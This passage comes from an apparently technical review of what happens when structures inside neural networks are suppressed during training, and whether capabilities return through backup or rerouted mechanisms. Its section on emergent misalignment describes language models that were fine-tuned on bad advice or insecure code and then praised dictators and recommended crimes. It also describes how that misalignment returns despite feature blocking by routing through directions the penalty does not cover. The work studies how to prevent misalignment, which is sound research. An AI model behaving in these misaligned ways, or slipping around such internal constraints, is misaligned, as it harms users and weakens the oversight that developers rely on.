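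The harm could also be a side effect of the penalty's strength, since a strong penalty on almost any property might disrupt a network whose weights are still random. Strongly rewarding selectivity for the first four epochs also hurt performance. Ranadive and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training finds roughly the right amount of selectivity, but it would fit equally well with the idea that any strong interference at that stage does harm. They did not run the obvious control, an equally strong early penalty on a property unrelated to class.

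### Blocks of near-identical layers

Researchers have removed a second structure from image classifiers without losing accuracy. When a network is very deep or wide for the amount of training data, many consecutive layers can have almost the same representations, a pattern called *block structure*. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced it to a small number of pictures that share a simple feature, such as a blue background. These pictures produce very large activations that point in roughly the same direction in every layer of the block. A network trained from another seed may respond this way to white backgrounds instead.

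To remove the block, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the fraction f of each layer's variance that lies along its main direction, and added a penalty to the loss whenever f exceeded 20%:

λ max(f − 0.2, 0)

A layer with f = 0.7 therefore adds 0.5λ, and a layer with f = 0.15 adds nothing. The penalty eliminated the block structure, and average accuracy was slightly higher in all 14 reported combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 94.5% for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 74.0% to 75.2% for a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100. The largest gain was 1.4 points, for a network trained on 6% of CIFAR-10.

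These gains suggest that accuracy never depended on the block structure, but they don't establish that the structure is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the penalty may have improved accuracy through other effects. They also tuned its strength, which gave the penalised networks an extra setting to optimise.

The penalised networks may have had little to replace. In three networks trained without the penalty, leaving the 10% most dominant pictures out of the analysis made the block disappear, although the weights had not changed. The layers had looked nearly identical because of how they represented those pictures, while their representations of the other 90% already differed.

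## Language models fine-tuned with features blocked or removed

The penalties on attention, copying and class selectivity all acted on networks that started from random weights. Fine-tuning instead continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The model already has many internal features, so if researchers block some of them, it may be able to use others rather than build a replacement from scratch.

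In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) blocked 20 features while fine-tuning a language model to give bad advice. After one pass through the data, the model had learned the task, and the unwanted side effect of harmful answers to unrelated questions was much weaker than without blocking. With further training the harmful answers came back, although the penalty on the blocked features stayed close to zero.

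### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow task to general behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not cause it.

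Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore worked in a setting where ordinary fine-tuning reliably produces it.

### Choosing features by steering

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers, and looked for features in the output of layer 20. They found them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector h as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

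h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is a feature, and its non-negative weight z measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. This SAE has about 131,000 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers, but only a few are active at a time. The SAE stays fixed while the language model changes.

To choose the features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice without the penalty, which made it broadly misaligned. They then compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts in the original and misaligned models, and kept the 250 features whose activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most.

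A feature may change along with misalignment without contributing to it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore next tested features by *steering*, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token without changing the weights. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when pushed one way and the misaligned model better behaved when pushed the other way. They scored each feature by adding the two effects. For example, if steering raises the original model's misalignment from 0% to 15% and lowers the misaligned model's from 40% to 30%, the score is 25 points. They tried a range of strengths for each promising feature, rejected any that made more than 10% of answers incoherent, and selected 20 features.

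### A penalty that works in one direction

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then started again from the original model and fine-tuned it with the loss

L = L_task + λL_block

At each token of a training answer, L_block compares the 20 features with their values in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(z − z_original, 0)²

For a feature that falls with misalignment, the two values swap places. If a rising feature has an original value of 0.5, a new value of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.09 before scaling by λ, and a new value of 0.2 gives none. The penalty stops fine-tuning from strengthening the feature but does not remove the activation that was already there. λ has to be large because the squared differences are small. With λ = 1,000, a single feature that rose by 0.03 at every token would add 0.9 to the loss.

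### What the blocked models learned

After one epoch of training on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of answers to 29 new test prompts were misaligned, compared with none in the original model. The rate fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent.

The same 20 features, chosen using only financial advice, also worked when the model was trained on other subjects, such as health or legal advice. Averaged over six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The trained task was to give bad advice on one subject, so the model had to give one kind of harmful answer without giving others. A variant with 42 features did better, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for its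 gain on the trained task (25% and 40%).

Several controls link the effect to these particular features. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activation had changed most reduced it only partly. Randomising the penalty's directions weakened the effect. The features also seem to work together. Misalignment dropped sharply when the blocked set grew from 10 to 13 features, but blocking only the three added features had little effect.

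However, transfer between subjects may have limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code increased it.

With the 20 features blocked, the model still learned to give bad financial advice at about the usual rate, so this task probably never depended much on them. Nobody has compared how ordinary and blocked models produce the advice, so the blocked model may instead have learned a new route. Blocking features that a task does need can lower performance. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features related to mortality while fine-tuning a medical language model lowered its performance, but blocking the same number of features related to data artefacts raised it.

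Part of the incoherence came from the later layers. The penalty at layer 20 directly affects only the weights up to that layer, so layers 21 to 32 can adapt to the constrained activations. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%, but incoherence stayed near its usual level even at λ = 50,000, and the model learned the trained task equally well.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

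When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. These runs used a constant learning rate, while the rate in the earlier experiment fell to zero, so their first epoch does not exactly repeat that experiment.

L_block stayed near zero throughout, so the penalty remained strong enough to hold the features down on the training data. But it covers only tokens in the training answers, which give financial advice, so the same features may not have stayed low when the model answered questions about other things. Measuring the 20 features on the test prompts would check this.

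Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, which could all be true at once:

| Explanation | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The features changed meaning, so the penalty no longer hit its target | Check whether the SAE still reconstructs layer 20 | It does |
| Other directions in layer 20 carry the misalignment | Search the changed model for new features | Found, but weaker |
| Later layers learned to bypass the block | Freeze layers 21 to 32 | Misalignment still returns |

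The test of the first explanation is weak because an SAE can reconstruct a vector well even if the vector now uses different features, or if a feature now plays a different part in the model's computation. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that a model's raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 to their original values on four fine-tuning tasks. On one of those tasks, however, the similarity of the SAE features computed from them fell to 0.557 in a late layer. SAE feature activations can therefore change substantially while the raw activations appear stable. This is not direct evidence that the features changed meaning, since they may only have become more or less active.

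The freezing test is much more informative. If misalignment returns while layers 21 to 32 keep their original weights, its return doesn't require changes in those layers, although such changes might still contribute when the layers aren't frozen.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. In one experiment, they replaced the misaligned model's activations on the prompt with the original model's, one layer at a time. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. In a second experiment, they replaced the activation at layer 20 for every token the model generated. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, although the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights.

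The second experiment shows that the misalignment passes through layer 20 as the model writes its answer. It does not show which directions carry the misalignment, because the patch replaces the whole vector, including the 20 blocked features and everything else that fine-tuning changed.

### The evidence for rerouting

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned. The 20 best features they found had an average steering score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. Some features in layer 20 could therefore still control misalignment, though less strongly. Steering shows what a feature can do when an experimenter adjusts it, which may differ from what it does without steering.

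They then trained again with 100 features blocked, drawn from the searches on the ordinary misaligned model and on the model in which misalignment had returned. Misalignment was consistently lower over several epochs, but it still came back. The reduction may have come from the larger number of blocked features rather than their source. In their one-epoch experiments, blocking more features generally reduced misalignment, while the source made little difference at a given set size. A fairer test would compare this set with 100 features from the first search alone.

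A penalty at layer 32, closer to the output and with newly selected features, worked much less well than the one at layer 20. This comparison is also imperfect, because the SAE for layer 32 came from a version of the model without instruction training.

There is good evidence that misalignment can return without changes to later layers, and that it passes through layer 20 when it does. There is moderate evidence that it uses other directions in that layer, and weaker evidence that these form a new route, since an ordinary fine-tuned model might use them alongside the 20 blocked ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the trained task. Longer training could therefore strengthen directions that the penalty never covered, even if the penalty did not cause the model to use them. Comparing the new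 features in blocked and unblocked models after the same number of epochs would help to distinguish the effect of the penalty from that of longer training.

According to Nadaf, Runjin Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing the direction for an unwanted character trait did not work, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions during training. This related failure makes rerouting more plausible.

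### Removing directions during fine-tuning

A penalty discourages the use of a direction, whereas a projection removes it. Honarvar used projection to remove directions from the gradient. In concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues used it to remove chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. They found these directions by comparing a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so the method first requires a misaligned model, as BLOCK-EM does. Nadaf reports that concept ablation fine-tuning reduced misalignment about tenfold.

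Nadaf tested a version that needs no misaligned model. The directions came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful, and used the difference in activations to get four directions at each of three layers. Removing these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Misalignment did not return in a second epoch.

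However, performance on the trained task also fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf notes that this figure comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so anything that makes answers better behaved automatically lowers it. Even so, the experiment can't show that the model found another way to do its task. The absence of returning misalignment is also hard to compare with the BLOCK-EM results, because a model that never learned to give bad advice had less to generalise from.

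The projection's effect depends as much on what it acts on as on which directions it removes. When Nadaf removed the directions from the weight updates but not from the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without intervention. The model could evidently learn to be misaligned through weight changes in other directions. Editing the weights after training did not work either. Nadaf projected the directions out of weight matrices that write to the residual stream, then searched the edited model again. About 97% of what the search found lay inside the directions the edit was supposed to remove.

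Steering a model away from an unwanted direction during fine-tuning can increase the behavior it is meant to prevent. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), steering away from a misalignment direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the steering making the activation negative along that direction, which creates pressure for training to compensate. A projection sets the activation along the direction to zero and creates no such pressure. The experiment used one seed per condition and a model with 7 billion parameters.

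In a small study, *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) also compares removing features during fine-tuning with removing them afterwards. Enkhbayar set four SAE features to zero in a model that had learned to write insecure code. With the weights fixed, 88% of the model's outputs still contained insecure code. After fine-tuning with the features held at zero, none did. Enkhbayar suggests that other pathways compensated when the weights were fixed, but did not trace them. The fine-tuning itself may have removed the behaviour in the other condition. Testing this would require the same fine-tuning with the features left active.

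### Relearning after pruning

Other researchers have removed a concept first and then trained the model to recover it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and to other words, and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task. Retraining can change the remaining neurons, whereas self-repair occurs in a model with fixed weights.

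The table shows the average F1 score over three runs. F1 combines the share of the names a model finds that are correct with the share of the real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
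| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability and regained most of it within two epochs. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so the recovery may mainly show that half the neurons are enough to relearn the task, with help from what they had learned before fine-tuning.

The DistilGPT2 results also cast doubt on whether the pruning removed the neurons most important to the model's performance. Pruning random neurons lowered performance far more than pruning the place-name neurons, which lowered it by only 0.049. Lo and colleagues interpret the faster recovery after targeted pruning as a sign of a special response to losing a concept, but those models had also lost much less performance.

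After retraining, more of the neurons most responsive to place names were in earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of these neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the highest share moved from layer 6 to layer 5. In GPT-2, these neurons were spread more evenly across the model.

Some of this shift would have happened without any relearning, because the pruning removed the most responsive neurons, many of them in the last layer, and left less responsive ones there. Changes during retraining are better evidence of relearning. In that period, average responsiveness in DistilBERT rose more in layer 4 than in layers 5 and 6. But this measure ranks neurons against one another, so it shows where the concept is relatively strong, not how much of it the model has regained.

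The neurons that took over place names had often responded to related words before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", among other words. After two epochs of retraining, it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, the words it responded to most strongly again included "Bronze", along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, though they caution that the relationship is unclear. If they are right, the model reused and extended existing features instead of developing a new way to recognise places. Nobody has tested this by removing the neurons that took over and checking whether performance falls again.

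### A silent output in a toy autoencoder

A network can also stop reporting a feature without losing its internal representation of it. *Hidden not Deleted* demonstrates this in its sixteen-feature autoencoder. The encoder produces the four compressed numbers, and the decoder computes each output as

output = max(score + bias, 0)

The score is a weighted sum of the four numbers. After ordinary training, the experimenters add the square of one feature's output to the loss. The output that minimizes this penalty plus the reconstruction error is 1/17 of the true value, so an input of 0.85 should give 0.05. An output this small would still distinguish inputs with the feature from those without it, but training mostly pushes the output to zero.

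Suppose the feature adds 0.3 to the score and the bias is −0.5. The output is then 0 whether the feature is present or not. Changing the bias back to −0.1 gives an output of 0.2 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, provided nothing else affects the score.

The experimenters restored the bias in 30 networks whose encoders had stayed fixed during suppression. They measured the probability that an input with the feature gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The change raised this probability from 0.504 to 0.820, close to the 0.853 before suppression. But in a larger group of 100 networks, a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms caught only 35.5% of the inputs with the feature.

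A fixed encoder preserves the feature by construction, so the case where the encoder can also change is more interesting. The table uses the same measure and adds two probes, separate models trained to detect the feature from the four hidden numbers.

| Method of detection | Encoder fixed | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output with its bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
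| Decision-tree probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |

With a trainable encoder, the feature's contribution to the hidden activations shrank to about 1% of its original size. Restoring the bias no longer worked, and a linear probe did little better than chance. A more flexible probe still detected the feature well above chance, but adding a small amount of noise reduced that probe's score to 0.502.

The representation shrank mainly because of training on the other outputs, rather than the penalty on the suppressed one. Training only the other fifteen outputs reduced the feature's contribution from 0.2 to 0.0025, while training only the suppressed output reduced it to 0.176. All sixteen features share four numbers, so a feature that no output needs interferes with the others, and training reduces it. In a network with more room for its features, this pressure could be weaker and more of the hidden feature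 might survive.

The toy network is far simpler than a language model, but it suggests a further check on BLOCK-EM. An SAE feature can also be zero while a weaker signal remains in the activations. A probe trained on layer 20 of the blocked model could test whether some of the information the 20 features represented remains in a form the penalty does not measure.

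## What a kept or lost capability can show

A test score after suppression shows whether a network still has a capability, but not why the network kept or lost it. Each of the eight explanations predicts the result of a further experiment, so researchers can test them separately. The last column gives one case for each experiment and how far researchers have pursued it.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it | Case |
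|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | Ablate the structure and any backups in ordinary networks | No more harm than from matched random ablations | Induction heads on few-shot tasks (done, without a search for backups) |
| Incomplete suppression | Search for the structure in other forms, then remove what turns up | The capability falls | Class selectivity (search only) |
| Backup component | Ablate the candidate in an ordinary network before and after removing the structure | It matters far more afterwards | Name movers in GPT-2 Small (done) |
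| New route | Ablate the candidate in suppressed and ordinary networks | It matters only in suppressed ones | BLOCK-EM (not done) |
| Necessity | Train longer, enlarge the network and suppress the structure in other ways | The capability never returns without the structure | Syntactic attention in BERT (not done) |
| Too little training | Train longer | The capability arrives late | Blocked directions of learning (not done) |
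| Unsuitable network | Try a larger network or another design | The capability appears without the structure | Copying penalty in small GPT-2 models (not done) |
| Collateral damage | Suppress something unrelated just as strongly, or lift the suppression | Equal harm, or recovery without the structure | Early selectivity penalty (lifted, but no matched control) |

Lifting the suppression is most informative when researchers track whether the capability or the structure returns first. If the capability recovers before the structure does, or without it, the penalty itself caused the harm. If the capability recovers only after the structure, that is evidence that it depends on the structure. The BERT networks released late from their penalty would be a good test, but Chen and colleagues report few grammar scores for them.

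Tests on unfamiliar inputs can also help, since two networks with different mechanisms may be equally accurate on familiar inputs but fail on different unfamiliar ones. The image classifiers with less class selectivity, for example, were more robust to blur and noise but less robust to adversarial attacks. Different mistakes suggest different mechanisms more strongly than identical mistakes suggest a shared one. Comparing mistakes can't distinguish a network that uses the Clock algorithm from one that uses the Pizza algorithm if both add numbers perfectly.

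### Telling a new route from a backup

Ablating a supposed replacement in both suppressed and ordinary networks is not quite enough to show that it is one. Suppose guessing scores 50% on a task, and a suppressed network scores 90% but falls to 50% without one head. The table shows two hypothetical results, in per cent, for ablating the matching head in an ordinary network.

| The head in the ordinary network | Intact | Structure removed | Head removed | Both removed |
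|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a backup | 95 | 90 | 94 | 50 |
| Has no such function | 95 | 50 | 94 | 50 |

Removing only the head lowers performance by one point in either case. The cases differ when the experimenter removes the structure, because the ordinary network then keeps its capability only if it has a backup. Removing both the structure and the head shows whether this head is the backup. A new route would produce results like those in the second row.

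Networks trained from different seeds can have similar heads in different places, so researchers have to match heads by what they attend to and what they write to the output. They also need several ordinary runs and several checkpoints. A mechanism may be present early in ordinary training and then fade, as the Pizza-like pattern did in one network with ordinary attention.

Before suppressing a structure, researchers also need to decide what counts as part of it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues ablated the heads that copy exact tokens, and the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word, because the concept heads were still copying its meaning. A test with random tokens would show a loss of copying, since random tokens have no meaning to paraphrase, but a test that accepted paraphrases would show much of it intact. Depending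 on the definition, the concept heads are either a part of the copying structure that was left unsuppressed or an alternative to it.

### Irrelevant or redundant

If accuracy survives retraining without some of the input, that input may have been irrelevant or redundant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), which evaluates methods that rank the pixels of a picture by their importance to a classifier. For each method, they replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in both the training and test pictures with an average colour value, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. They then trained five new networks from scratch.

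The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall. Several popular ranking methods did no better than a control that replaced pixels at random.

Retraining can hide the drop in accuracy that removing inputs causes in a fixed model. Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried any information about the answer. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. The accuracy of a linear model with fixed weights fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until informative inputs were removed too.

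The reason is probably the source of noise that all the inputs shared. A model could use an uninformative input to estimate the noise and subtract it from an informative one. Retrained models could cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone, because each mixed signal and noise in a different proportion. So the original model did use the 12 inputs, although the task did not require them.

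Hooker and colleagues recommend detecting redundancy by removing inputs in stages and looking for a sudden fall in performance. The same idea applies to structures. If any one of three heads can do a task, blocking one or two has little effect, and blocking the third removes the capability. If all three are irrelevant, performance stays flat. Emergent misalignment showed a similar sharp fall when BLOCK-EM went from 10 blocked features to 13. The method can still miss redundancy if a fourth head can also do the task and is left unblocked, because performance then stays flat and the other three look irrelevant.

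### Scores for a structure

Researchers often measure how strongly a structure is present and treat a high score as a sign that the network relies on it. Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz tested this assumption in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by encouraging induction heads instead of suppressing them.

They added short copying exercises to the training text. Each consisted of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural passages on average, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds per setting and the same amount of computation for every version at a given size.

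In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. But at one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with 6 in the best model trained with exercises. The claim in the paper's summary that the exercises reliably increase induction activity is therefore too strong.

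Models with higher scores were not better at in-context learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the versions differed by a few tenths of a point. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word, they performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly best at one billion parameters.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and, as a control, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in score on the simpler tasks, first for ablating induction heads and then for random heads.

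| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every model size, ablating induction heads hurt the natural-text model most. Sabry and Belz conclude that this model relies more on its induction heads, and that the exercises create redundant ones. They suggest that the early exercises recruit several heads, which later back one another up.

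The control weakens that conclusion. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between the two ablations is 10.4 points for the natural-text model, 14.1 for the model with forward copies and 12.5 for the model with both, so by this measure the natural-text model depends less on its induction heads than either of those. At 0.13 billion, random ablation raised the natural-text model's score by 17%, which suggests that chance could account for much of the variation at that size. The reported pattern is clearest at one billion, where the gap is 15.5 points for the natural-text model and between 4.7 and 13.6 for the others.

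The ablation was also less precise than its name suggests. Sabry and Belz describe it as removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, but the layers have only 12 to 24 heads, so this must mean one head per layer. In the smallest natural-text model, only 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive induction score.

A model's induction score is a poor guide to how much it depends on its induction heads. In the smallest models, the exercises raised induction scores and reduced the damage from ablation. At one billion parameters, the natural-text model had the highest scores, and ablation damaged it the most. Someone who knew only the scores could not have predicted both results. Low scores can also mislead. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports better copying in models with fewer induction heads, because another component does the copying.

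The exercises took the place of natural text, and the models trained with them predicted natural text less well. At one billion parameters, their perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) was 14.9, compared with 14.1 for the natural-text model. The natural-text model may have done better on the few-shot tasks simply because it was a better language model.

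### What a random control leaves out

A random control shows how much harm comes from the size of an intervention. In the HAPAX experiments, random masking left copying almost unchanged. Şahin and colleagues found that it also barely changed the loss on unseen text, which after 5,000 steps was 2.70 with random masking, 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. The control cannot show how much of the HAPAX model's extra loss comes from a lost ability to copy and how much from a learned tendency not to copy.

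A random control is also easy to beat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and again with single MLP neurons.

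| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers did more harm than removing an equal number of random parts of the same types. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much harm. The comparison with random parts therefore showed that the circuit's parts were important to the model, but not that they were specifically important to the task. In one model, the six circuits had 17 parts in common, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do general processing that every task needs.

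The same mistake is possible with a suppressed network. If ablating a supposed replacement destroys the capability, the ablation may have broken something the whole network uses. Researchers could test this by measuring unrelated capabilities after the same ablation, or by ablating a part that is equally important to some other task.

Few neurons recur across examples of the same task, even within one ordinary model. Finding different neurons in a suppressed network is therefore poor evidence that it uses a new mechanism.

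The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani estimated importance with two methods, and the resulting circuits of heads and layers for the same task had only 23% of their combined parts in common. Under one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A researcher who used one method on the suppressed network and the other on the ordinary one could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

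### Larger and differently built networks

A larger network may keep some of a capability that a smaller one loses under the same ablation. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the experimenters replaced the output of every induction head with zeros while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference at any size.

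The results from the two smaller models alone would have suggested that only induction heads can do any of the task in such a network. The larger model may have another mechanism, or it may have induction heads too weak for the search to detect.

A network can be unsuitable for reasons other than its size. Godey and Artzi, who built the copy-paste models, found that ordinary transformers fail a very simple copying task when the vocabulary is large. They trace the difficulty mainly to the output layer, which compresses the training signal before it reaches the rest of the network. Attention heads could do the copying, but they receive too little of the signal to learn it well. When a network with a suppressed structure fails to learn an alternative, the cause may likewise be a part of the network unrelated to that structure.

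### A comparison with genetics

Genetics has a similar contrast between sudden and permanent loss. A *knockout* disables a gene through a mutation, while a *knockdown* reduces the amount of its product, for instance with a molecule that blocks its messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of the gene from which a cell makes protein. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, describe many cases in which a knockout unexpectedly does less harm than a knockdown.

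Their main example is *egfl7*, a gene involved in building blood vessels in zebrafish. Knocking it down causes severe defects, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* have no obvious ones. The mutants, unlike the knockdown fish, produce more of some related proteins, which seem to compensate. This resembles the difference between a network that learns without a structure and one that loses it after training.

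Toxic side effects of the knockdown could have produced the same contrast. The experimenters therefore gave the knockdown molecule to the mutants, which already lacked a working gene, so any new harm would have to come from something other than losing that gene. These fish developed few or no defects, which counts against toxicity. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* reports a similar test on fruit flies, but its results suggested side effects of the knockdown instead of compensation in the mutants.

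Neural network researchers could borrow this control by applying an ablation to a network that had never formed the structure. If performance fell as far as in an ordinary network, the ablation would probably be damaging something other than the structure. Experimenters would first have to rule out the possibility that the suppressed network uses the same location for its replacement.

Some genetic compensation also works much like self-repair. The protein made by the mouse gene *Rpl22* normally limits the activity of a related gene, *Rpl22l1*. When *Rpl22* is missing, *Rpl22l1* becomes more active and the mice make proteins normally. Backup name movers similarly copy a name more when the name movers have not already copied it.

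The comparison does not hold for what triggers the compensation in cases like *egfl7*. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, explain that the trigger is the breakdown of faulty mRNA, not the loss of the protein. Fragments of this mRNA increase the activity of genes with a similar sequence, some of which happen to do a similar job. Deleting the whole gene leaves no faulty mRNA, so there is little or no compensation and the effects are more severe.

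Training changes a network's weights in response to errors, so the network is under pressure to compensate only if losing the structure makes its outputs worse. Deleting an attention head completely does not remove that pressure. In cells, by contrast, the response can continue after the lost function returns. El-Brolosy and Stainier cite mouse cells with a mutated actin gene in which a related gene stayed overactive even after experimenters restored the missing actin.

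Geneticists also disagree about how much compensation there is to explain. Arana and Sánchez (2024), in *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, argue that many differences between knockouts and knockdowns in zebrafish arise because the mother leaves working mRNA and protein in the egg. A mutant embryo can use these for a while, so it has not fully lost the gene's function. This is similar to incomplete suppression in a neural network. Compensation triggered by faulty mRNA is also not universal. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* found no sign of it in wild yeast.

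Yeast offers a closer parallel to retraining. After losing a gene, it may accumulate mutations in other genes that partly or fully restore what was lost. As in training, these changes persist because they improve performance, and they can produce a solution the original organism did not have.

### How many runs it takes to find an alternative

Even with perfect controls, a few training runs say little about how often an alternative appears. Suppose that a fraction f of suppressed runs find one. The probability that n independent runs all fail to is

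(1 − f)ⁿ

The largest f that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none with an alternative | 95% upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If none of n runs finds a substitute, the 95% upper bound on how often such runs would find one is about 3/n when n is large. With only three seeds, the number in the BERT study, every run could fail to find a substitute even if more than half of all such runs would find one. If all three runs find a substitute, the 95% lower bound on its frequency is still only 37%. One success in three leaves the frequency very uncertain, with a 95% lower bound of 2% and a 95% upper bound of 86%.

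A few seeds can be enough to detect a large difference in average performance. In the smallest copy-paste models, for example, Godey and Artzi found improvements 15 to 40 times as large as the standard deviation between seeds. But a mechanism that appears in only one run out of ten will usually not show up in so few runs.

These bounds assume that researchers recognise every alternative. If their search detects only half of them, finding none in ten runs gives an upper bound of 52% on the true frequency instead of 26%, and finding none in three runs gives no useful bound. Extra checkpoints, test questions or attention heads from the same run do not tighten the bounds, because they are not independent training runs. Results from several seeds at one penalty strength also do not show what would happen at another strength or in a larger network.

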